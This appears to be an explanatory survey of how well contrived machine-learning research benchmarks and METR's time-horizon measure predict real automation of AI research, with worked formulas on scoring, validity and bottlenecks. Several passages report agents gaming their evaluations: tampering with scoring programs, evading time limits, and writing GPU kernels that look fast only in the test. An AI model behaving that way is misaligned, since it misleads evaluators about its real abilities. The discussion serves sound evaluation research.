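# Do contrived research tasks predict real automation of machine learning research and development?

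## Test tasks, research automation and what it means to predict

Contrived research tasks are short machine learning problems that evaluators set for AI systems. To make performance easier to measure, the tasks have a time limit and an automatic score, allow no help from colleagues, and sometimes ban an obvious method. The systems tested are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can write code, run it and react to the result. AI companies and outside evaluators use the scores to judge how close the field is to research automation, in which AI does some or all of the work of developing AI systems. How well the scores support that judgement is an open question, because an agent may do well on a contrived task and still add little to the work of a real laboratory, or do badly and add a good deal.

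*1GC-7RC* (2026), for example, is a set of seven machine learning challenges. An agent gets between 40 and 120 minutes per challenge on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip researchers use to train AI models. In six of the seven, it must train its model from scratch. It has no internet access, cannot install new software, and may not change the program that computes its score. RE-Bench, a suite described in the next section, allows eight hours and forbids certain arithmetic operations in one task.

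A laboratory researcher, by contrast, starts without a fixed problem or measure of success. Much of the job is deciding, over months, which ideas deserve effort and computing power and which to drop. People at OpenAI still make those choices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), even though by August 2026 its research agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

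### The stages of AI research

The most detailed public inventory of this work is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, modelled the inventory on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose, because its nearest entry, for computer and information research scientists, begins with developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could mean almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's staff listed more than sixty tasks and sorted them into six stages. OpenAI later used the same stages to classify its agents' output, and the middle column below follows its definitions. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of how much of each stage a typical contrived task leaves to the agent.

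| Stage | Work in a laboratory | What a contrived task leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Almost nothing: the designers chose the problem |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Ideas for improving one given measure |
| Build | Code and datasets | Most of the code, seldom the data |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Short runs on one or a few GPUs |
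| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Its own results |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Little or nothing |

Coverage is uneven partly because of how evaluators began. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* observed that research groups had started piecemeal, with tasks that intuitively seemed relevant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks still mainly concerned software engineering and left out much of the rest, including how researchers come up with ideas and rank them. Contrived tasks mostly fall on the engineering side of the division used in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025. It separates the tasks of research scientists (forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results, allocating computing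 power) from those of research engineers (writing experiment code, fixing bugs, keeping runs from crashing).

That half matters a great deal because, as OpenAI describes research, a failure at any step can constrain the whole process. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated the output of OpenAI's agents, so the tests cover the kind of work for which at least one leading laboratory has used agents most. By August the output had grown in all six stages, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of it. A benchmark that includes no planning can't be used to predict when that will change.

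In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extended its tests to work that calls for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task the models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful; in another the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Scoring the evaluation-design task took human effort, because people had to read the designs.

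Epoch AI's inventory is also limited because it describes how people do research now. Agents may not need to write each other memos, and future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A list of human tasks would miss that progress.

### Simplifications and artificial prohibitions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models on equal terms. A benchmark for research must differ from real research somewhere, and it can do so in two ways. A simplification removes part of the real work, such as colleagues, large amounts of computing power or doubt about the goal. An artificial prohibition bans a method that real researchers would be free to use, so that known solutions fail.

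Designers simplify tasks mainly to keep costs down and make results comparable. *FML-bench* (2026) contains 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, each of which gives the agent an established method in a public codebase to improve. One validation run has to finish within 40 minutes on one GPU, so a full attempt of 100 steps takes a few days at most. All agents use the same tools for editing code and running experiments, so if one agent beats another, the likely reason is its research strategy. Strong results in real laboratories are harder to attribute, because they may owe as much to the team or the computing budget as to the idea.

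Prohibitions mostly serve to rule out shortcuts. Outside a test, a practitioner would often adapt a pretrained model, one that somebody else has already trained on a large dataset. *1GC-7RC* bans downloading one, so the agent has to train a good model itself. Bans can also guard against memorised answers. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, so their training data may include a well-known problem together with its solution, which evaluators call contamination. If the known solution breaks the rules, an agent can't get a good score by recall alone.

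Designers can also guard against contamination without the odd rules by choosing their material carefully. *ResearchGym* (2026) does this with five research tasks, divided into 39 sub-tasks, that can all run on a single GPU. In one run, an agent beat the human reference solution to a problem from a paper highlighted by a leading machine learning conference in 2025, but the agents could not do this reliably.

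Some rules that look contrived forbid behaviour that a laboratory would also object to from its staff. Coding agents regularly try to cheat on benchmarks, so 1GC-7RC locks the scoring program, inspects logs, files and tool calls after each run, and disqualifies any agent that has tampered with the scorer or evaded the time limit.

Contrivance can make a task easier or harder than real work, so whether a score overstates or understates what the agent could do in a laboratory depends on the task. A clear goal and an instant score surely help the agent. But an agent with one GPU and nobody to consult lacks things that a laboratory would provide, and a prohibition, such as a ban on pretrained models, deliberately makes the task harder. An agent that fails under that ban might still be useful to a team that has plenty of pretrained models.

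Automatic scoring can mislead in a more direct way. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, and faster kernels make training cheaper. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that times each kernel in isolation on a fixed input. An agent can exploit this by writing a kernel that looks fast in the test but breaks or slows down inside a real model. The study therefore also measures how much each kernel speeds up an actual training run. This is a small example of the wider problem that an easily measured score can differ from the outcome people want.

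### Predictor, criterion and correlation

In research on testing, the predictor is the test score used to make a forecast, and the criterion is the real outcome being forecast. In the kernel example, the isolated timing is the predictor and the speed-up in training is the criterion. For research automation, the predictor is a benchmark score and the criterion is some measure of what a laboratory gains. Choosing that measure is hard enough to need its own section.

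Correlation expresses how closely the two move together. For a group of models with scores x and outcomes y, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, the usual coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 there is no linear relation. When x is a test score and y is the criterion, r is called the validity coefficient of the test.

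The formula compares each value only with its own group's average and then divides by the spread, so the validity coefficient can be perfect whether the effect on the laboratory is trivial or enormous. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a benchmark. If a laboratory that adopts them works 5, 10 and 15 per cent faster, the correlation is 1. It is also 1 if the gains are 100, 200 and 300 per cent.

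Calculating r requires both scores and outcomes for a good number of models. Scores are plentiful, but outcomes come from a handful of companies that keep most of the details secret. As a result, the literature on AI agents contains far more argument about validity than measurement of it.

### Order, level and timing

People who cite a benchmark score may want it to predict which of two models is more useful for research (order), how much a laboratory gains from using a model (level), or when AI will take over a given part of the work, or all of it (timing). A test can predict order correctly and still fail to predict both level and timing.

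Predicting how models rank is the least demanding use of a test, because the ranking stays the same if contrivance raises or lowers every model's score by about the same amount. The prediction fails when contrivance favours some models over others, for instance when one developer has trained its model heavily on problems of the test's type.

Predicting level requires a link between points on the scale and results at work, and a high rank does not supply one. In a November 2026 test, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee. The index may well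 rank the models correctly, but a reader who knew only the index could not have told whether its leaders would meet that standard.

The stages of research that agents don't speed up also limit how much time agents can save. Suppose that building and running take up half the time of a project, and that agents cut that half to nothing. The project now takes half as long, and no further improvement at building or running can shorten it. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues add that the friction of fitting AI into real workplaces makes it unclear how directly benchmark gains turn into productivity. Anthropic, whose own models do very well on such tests, writes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks are informative about capability but cannot show how much AI is speeding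 up AI development.

To predict when automation will happen, a forecaster needs a trend in the scores, a threshold at which automation would follow, and some reason to expect the trend to continue that far. Forecasters often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability such as 50 per cent. *AI 2027*, a scenario, extended the trend in this measure to estimate when AI would surpass the best human programmers. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that pace, a forecaster who sets the threshold eight times too low predicts automation three doublings, or one year, too early. Quite large errors in the threshold therefore shift the date little when the trend is steep. Omitting a necessary ability is a more serious error. If automation also depends on choosing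 good research directions, and no task on the scale requires that, models can reach the threshold on schedule without automation following.

Benchmark progress sometimes also serves as the criterion, the sign that research has sped up. METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and found the company's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Any doubt about whether such tasks represent real research therefore applies to this estimate too.

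### Who needs the answer

Laboratories need to know how models rank when they choose one for their staff, and how much a model contributes to research when they apply their own safety policies. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read METR's findings as a sign that the company had already crossed that threshold. A benchmark that only ranks models could not show whether it had.

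In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. METR had much better access in its later investigation, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Public test scores remain among the few things that readers outside the company can check.

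Governments care most about the level and timing of automation. Toner and colleagues warn that people may lose control of a research process that AI increasingly runs, and that they may have less time to respond to its results. Chan and colleagues list decisions that depend on the pace of automation, including what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement. Lawmakers who trust a misleading score could act years too early or, probably worse, too late. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues noted that the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on indicators of research automation, so public knowledge came almost entirely from what companies chose to release.

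## How artificial research tasks are built and scored

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, is the suite that later research benchmarks most often cite. At the time, AI companies' safety policies had begun to treat automated research as a danger sign, but hardly any test compared agents directly with human researchers on realistic problems. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RE-Bench*, supplied seven such problems. Each has its own "environment", which is a computer with starter code, written instructions and a scoring program. The agent, or the person, has to do one of the following:

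- shorten the running time of a script that trains a language model further, without changing what the script produces
- write a fast GPU kernel that calculates running totals
- repair a language model whose word table, which turns words into numbers, is scrambled
- predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller runs
- build a language model without several common mathematical operations
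- train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions well
- write prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust

Most of the tasks on this list resemble work that laboratories do. For instance, companies that can't afford to train a very large model twice have good reason to predict its best settings from small runs. The ban on common operations has no everyday counterpart.

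### Reference solutions and time budgets

The environments measure success in different units, such as seconds or the share of problems solved, so Wijk and colleagues convert the results to a common scale. Each environment has a starting solution, which works badly, and a strong reference solution. If s is the agent's result, then

normalised score = (s − s_start) / (s_reference − s_start)

The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. An agent that beats the reference scores above 1, so one very high score can offset failures on other tasks when the scores are averaged.

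Some environments take a logarithm before this step. In the restricted language model task, s is found by subtracting 1.5 from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and taking the logarithm of the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the starting solution has a loss of 5.5 and the reference a loss of 2.5. Subtracting 1.5 leaves 4 and 1. An agent that reaches a loss of 3.5 is left with 2, which is halfway between 4 and 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it scores 0.5 even though it has closed two thirds of the gap in loss. Scoring this way makes sense if the last improvements are the hardest.

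For the human comparison, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82 per cent of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24 per cent.

Agents work much faster than people and can run repeatedly, so METR compared the two at equal total time. An agent given eight hours might do one long run or sixteen half-hour runs, of which only the best counts. Evaluators call this best-of-k sampling, where k is the number of runs. It raises scores a great deal when results vary. If a single run has a 10 per cent chance of an excellent result, the chance of at least one in sixteen runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent.

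With two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. No expert actually worked for 32 hours. METR used best-of-k for people too, so the 32-hour figure is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. It shows that extra attempts helped people more than they helped agents. Many readers concluded that people were better at sustained work, but the figure can't establish that because it doesn't measure what one researcher would have achieved in four days.

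Best-of-k also requires a way to tell which attempt is best. RE-Bench has a scoring program for this. A laboratory with sixteen drafts of a research idea usually has to ask a person to read them, and that person's time may cost more than producing the drafts did.

The 2024 results are out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses METR's public run logs, in which each run is scored as either a success or a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 45 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, in 97 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with the normalised scores, because a run that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one. They do show that the suite has little left to measure, even in Claude Opus 4.6, which is several generations older than today's best model.

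### A language model without division

The restricted task asks for a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words in a text. The usual design is a transformer, in which each word takes in information from the other words according to a set of weights. A function called softmax calculates the weights:

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. It needs exponentiation and division, which the environment's rules ban. The ban also rules out layer normalisation, which divides the numbers inside the network by their spread to keep them from becoming too large or too small during training. A transformer trains very poorly without these two parts.

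An agent can leave the weights unnormalised and multiply by small constants to keep the numbers in range. It can also switch to a convolutional network, in which each word draws on a fixed window of neighbours and no softmax is needed. In principle, it can even rebuild division from multiplication and subtraction. To find 1/4, for example, it can start with a guess of y = 0.3 and repeatedly replace y with y(2 − 4y), which gives 0.24 after one step and 0.2496 after two.

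Wijk and colleagues found that 2024 agents mostly kept trying slightly modified transformers despite poor results. Success on the task requires knowing what each part of the standard design is for, recognising unstable training, and giving up a familiar approach before the eight hours run out.

But the ban also excludes skills that matter more in ordinary work, such as finding the best existing implementation and adapting it. A laboratory that wanted a masked language model would get a better result sooner by using a standard transformer with well-tuned kernels or starting from a pretrained model. If exponentials were slow on a particular chip, the laboratory's engineers would first decide whether the saving was worth the effort, a decision the task does not include, before approximating them or changing the hardware.

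As with the ban on pretrained models, failure here is weak evidence about how useful an agent would be to a team with normal tools. Success is better evidence, but less so for newer models, because METR published the environments and text about them may have been in the training data.

### Competitions, replications and the suites of 2026

Other designers borrowed problems that people had already worked on. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent gets 24 hours and one GPU. Its score depends on where its entry would have ranked on the original leaderboard, which allows a comparison with thousands of people at no extra cost. The best agent of 2024 earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9 per cent of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1 per cent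 with eight.

A Kaggle competition begins late in the research process, because the organisers have already chosen the question, collected the data and fixed the measure of success. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) starts a little earlier and tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers with code written from scratch. Agents may not look at the original authors' code. The original authors helped write the scoring rubrics, which divide the papers into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model marks each one as met or not. Some requirements concern the code, some whether it ran and some whether the results match, so an agent can earn a fair amount of credit for sensible code that produces the wrong answer.

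The best agent in the original study scored 21 per cent. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, against 27 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model. Replication is real research work, and filling the gaps in a paper's description takes judgement. But the paper supplies the idea, the experiments and the results to aim for, none of which the original researchers had when they started.

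| Suite | Task | Main constraints | Parts of research left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improve a weak solution | Eight hours, fixed hardware, banned operations in one environment | Choosing the problem, long projects, colleagues |
| MLE-bench | Win a medal in a past competition | 24 hours, one GPU | Posing the question, collecting data |
| PaperBench | Reproduce a published paper | No access to the original code | Having the idea, designing the study |
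| 1GC-7RC | Train a model for a set challenge | 40 to 120 minutes, one GPU, no internet | Looking things up, mostly also reusing models |
| FML-bench | Improve an established method | 40 minutes per validation run, 100 steps | Choosing the method, large training runs |
| ResearchGym | Make progress on a recent paper's problem | One GPU | Choosing the question, large training runs |

Some suites from late 2026 try to include what older ones leave out. *ARE-bench* (2026) takes its tasks from the sessions and workspaces of real researchers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) sets open scientific problems. This protects against memorised answers, but there is no known solution to score against. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication to other sciences.

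Another approach is to make the tasks harder. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is a benchmark built with specialist partners in eleven domains, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, at 12 per cent, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led clearly in recursive self-improvement.

A model can score low on a hard suite for reasons other than low ability. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters, which stop a model from answering certain requests, lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. A laboratory that runs its own models without those filters could get better performance from them. Kan and colleagues also complain that some popular benchmarks are difficult only because their tasks are unfair, and say that writing tasks that are hard for the right reasons takes expertise in the field.

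### How METR calculates a time horizon

Percentage scores from different task suites can't be compared, and no single suite stays useful for long. METR's time horizon addresses both problems by rating every task by how long it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with tasks from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST and 66 short software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 2026 version as having 228 automatically scored tasks.

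To measure how long tasks take humans, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and generally the same tools as the agents, and typically about four people try each task. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task, because √(1 × 4) = 2, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5 hours. For the 29 per cent of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

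Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program, and correct the results. METR then fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The constant α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles.

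Take a model with α = 1.2 and β = 0.6, and measure t in hours. The formula then predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 50 per cent time horizon is four hours. For the 80 per cent horizon, the odds of success must be 4 to 1, so the log-odds must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving 1.2 − 0.6 log₂ t = 1.39 gives t ≈ 0.81 hours, or 48 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, roughly the ratio the original paper found for real models.

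Both horizons come from the same two numbers, α and β, so the 80 per cent figure isn't a separate measurement. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that, as a result, a model's 80 per cent horizon can go down when the model gets better at tasks on which it succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

A 50 per cent horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks belong to which group could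 get much more from the model than the 50 per cent figure suggests.

### What the designers say a horizon cannot show

A four-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is for people. METR rejects the common reading that the model can work alone for four hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so the people it times know as little about the project as the agent does. A regular team member, who already knows the code and remembers last week's discussion, would need less time. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. A model with a four-hour time horizon on these tasks would probably replace less than four hours of an experienced researcher's work.

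Horizons also differ between kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for vision-based computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also found lower success on messier tasks. None of the tasks in the original suite involves interacting with a person, although most human projects that last for months need collaboration. According to the note for METR, there is therefore no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It might describe an AI that can complete a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback.

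The same note explains why automatic scoring tends to overstate models' abilities. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts, and any automatically scored task can be used for this training. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones the laboratories train on, which is hard for a small nonprofit.

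A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research either. Some work is worth giving to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and a model that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. To work out the effect on speed, METR would need records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output.

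The author defends the trend. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an error that raises or lowers all the horizons together hardly affects that rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An untested possibility is that METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong too.

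Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with the scale. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared that with how long it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability.

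### Saturation

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some tasks right and others wrong. Epoch AI explains that if the tasks are too hard, bad and terrible models both score zero, and if they are too easy, good and excellent models both score 100 per cent. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when scores are too close to the top to distinguish between models. RE-Bench became saturated with Opus 4.6, at least when each run is scored only as a success or a failure.

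The time horizon has the same limit, but it is harder to notice because the formula always produces a number. If a model solves nearly every task in the suite, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond that of the longest tasks, where there is very little data to estimate it. Long tasks were scarce from the start. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

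METR's margins of error show the effect. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and decided by March that this was much too low. The test therefore gave a useful warning even when nearly saturated, although its estimate was too imprecise to show whether Opus 4.6's horizon was one working day or eight.

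Small choices in the analysis also start to matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of older models less. By May, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It still concluded, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. The most telling observation came from a separate, open-ended research task, in which the model made poor choices about which measures of success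 to focus on and which information to put first. Most of the suites described above choose the measures of success for the agent.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR released a new suite to address the shortage of hard tasks. It adds much longer tasks, as well as the judgement tasks described in the previous section. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

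Models continued to improve on tasks with a checkable answer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time in the original paper. METR similarly remarked in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which works out to one doubling every three and a half months.

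Results on judgement were weaker but had also improved. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the same article's report that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The ratings are probably the better guide because they allow a comparison over time, and they suggest that the models are close to producing something METR could use.

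Measurement is getting harder partly because the tasks are getting longer. It is affordable to pay several professionals for an afternoon on each task, but not for a week on each of hundreds of tasks. The human times for the new long tasks are therefore largely estimates, and a systematic error in them would distort the trend as well as the level. METR already had this worry about its older suite, where most of the longer tasks had no human timings.

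Judgement tasks take human effort to grade, and a grade such as "borderline above the bar" is much coarser than a measurement in hours. For now, METR can therefore measure progress most precisely on the tasks that least resemble choosing a research direction. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on judgement tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

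## What would count as productivity in an AI laboratory

Researchers can't calculate a validity coefficient for a research benchmark until they decide which outcome it should predict. "Productivity" is too vague, because an agent can save an engineer hours without helping the laboratory finish its next model any sooner. Psychologists who study hiring call this the criterion problem. Gottfredson (1991) writes in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* that they had produced hundreds of validity studies by the middle of the twentieth century before it became clear that they had taken much more care over the tests than over the measures of job performance. Researchers can check a test against a measure of job performance, but they usually have no higher standard for checking that measure.

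Critics accused researchers who validated employment tests of using whatever measure of success was most available. They often used training grades, although data compiled in 1966 showed that tests predict training results and job performance differently. A forecaster who checks one AI benchmark against another takes a similar risk, because the first may predict the second without predicting productivity in a laboratory.

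Gottfredson concludes that the right measure depends on what the organisation wants it for. A laboratory choosing a coding agent mostly needs to know how much time the agent saves, while a government that wants early warning of faster AI progress needs a quite different measure.

### From finished tasks to better models

Most benchmarks measure task completion, which means that the agent's result meets the stated requirements. Task completion can rise without saving anyone time if the results are unusable or take too long to check. For example, METR's *Notes* report that in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agent-written fixes that pass the tests.

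Time saved per task is the time a person would have needed without AI, minus the time spent with it, including writing instructions and checking the output. Large savings don't always produce much value. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. The reviews get done roughly 100 times faster, which seems to fit 16 hours of work into an eight-hour day. But hardly anyone would have spent eight hours a day on those reviews without AI, so they can't have been worth a full day's work.

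Value produced is how much the work contributes to the organisation's goals. An AI company also sells products, so its engineers can produce more value by improving an app while its research output stays the same.

Research output consists of new findings, methods and tools for building models. More of it doesn't necessarily make models improve faster, because testing ideas at scale takes computing power. If agents double the number of promising ideas but a company can still run only five large experiments a month, most of the extra ideas will wait. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Chan and colleagues cite this paper as an argument that, for experiments at the frontier, labour and computing power are each worth little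 without more of the other.

The pace of model improvement is how quickly new models become more capable. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR studies AI-driven research to forecast capabilities, so this pace is the outcome that matters most to METR. But the pace can also rise because a company has bought more chips, so a faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research.

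### Deficient and contaminated measures

A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of what matters, and contaminated if it picks up something irrelevant. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), uses both terms and illustrates contamination with a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee did very well on a reasoning test. The rating may then agree with the test score because the supervisor knew the score. The textbook section *Evaluating Criterion* explains that the seriousness of a deficiency depends on the importance of what is missing. Researchers may not have noticed that anything is missing.

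Lines of code are an incomplete measure of research because they leave out the choice of problem, the design of the experiment and the interpretation of the results. They also depend on coding style, since an agent may use twice as many lines as a person for the same function. To avoid the second problem, Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. A small but growing share of contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours of work by this estimate. This is better than counting lines, but a feature that nobody needs still counts for as much as a useful one that takes equally long to build.

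The number of experiments run is deficient as a measure of productivity because it doesn't reflect whether anyone learned anything. It is also contaminated, because it rises with the computing budget and whenever somebody restarts a crashed job. A team that replaces ten carefully chosen experiments with a hundred automatic variations raises its count tenfold and may learn less.

Self-reported speed-up is deficient partly because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers may stop thinking of an automated task as part of their job and so leave it out of their answers. Novelty and enthusiasm also contaminate it. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial, for instance, overestimated their gains by about 40 percentage points. Laboratory staff also tend to know how a new model scored on the main benchmarks. Like the supervisor in SIOP's example, they may report large gains partly because the scores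 were high, which would make the benchmarks look more valid than they are.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose that agents make 60 per cent of a laboratory's work ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 hours now takes 40 hours for the unchanged part and six for the accelerated part. The whole is therefore faster by a factor of

1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2

If a share s of the work becomes b times faster, the work as a whole becomes 1 / [(1 − s) + s/b] times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck of this kind once staff began to produce more code.

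The calculation is correct only if the laboratory keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions. But when some work becomes ten times cheaper, a sensible manager does more of it, for instance by running checks that used to cost too much. Cunningham shows that if people divide their time well, 2.2 is the lowest possible gain and ten the highest. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another:

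gain = [(1 − s) + s·b^(ε − 1)]^(1/(ε − 1))

With s = 0.6 and b = 10, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity ε | Relation between the two kinds of work | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Needed in fixed proportions | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | Poor substitutes | 2.9 |
| 1 (as a limit) | Share of time on each stays constant | 4.0 |
| 2 | Good substitutes | 6.4 |
| Infinite | Interchangeable | 10 |

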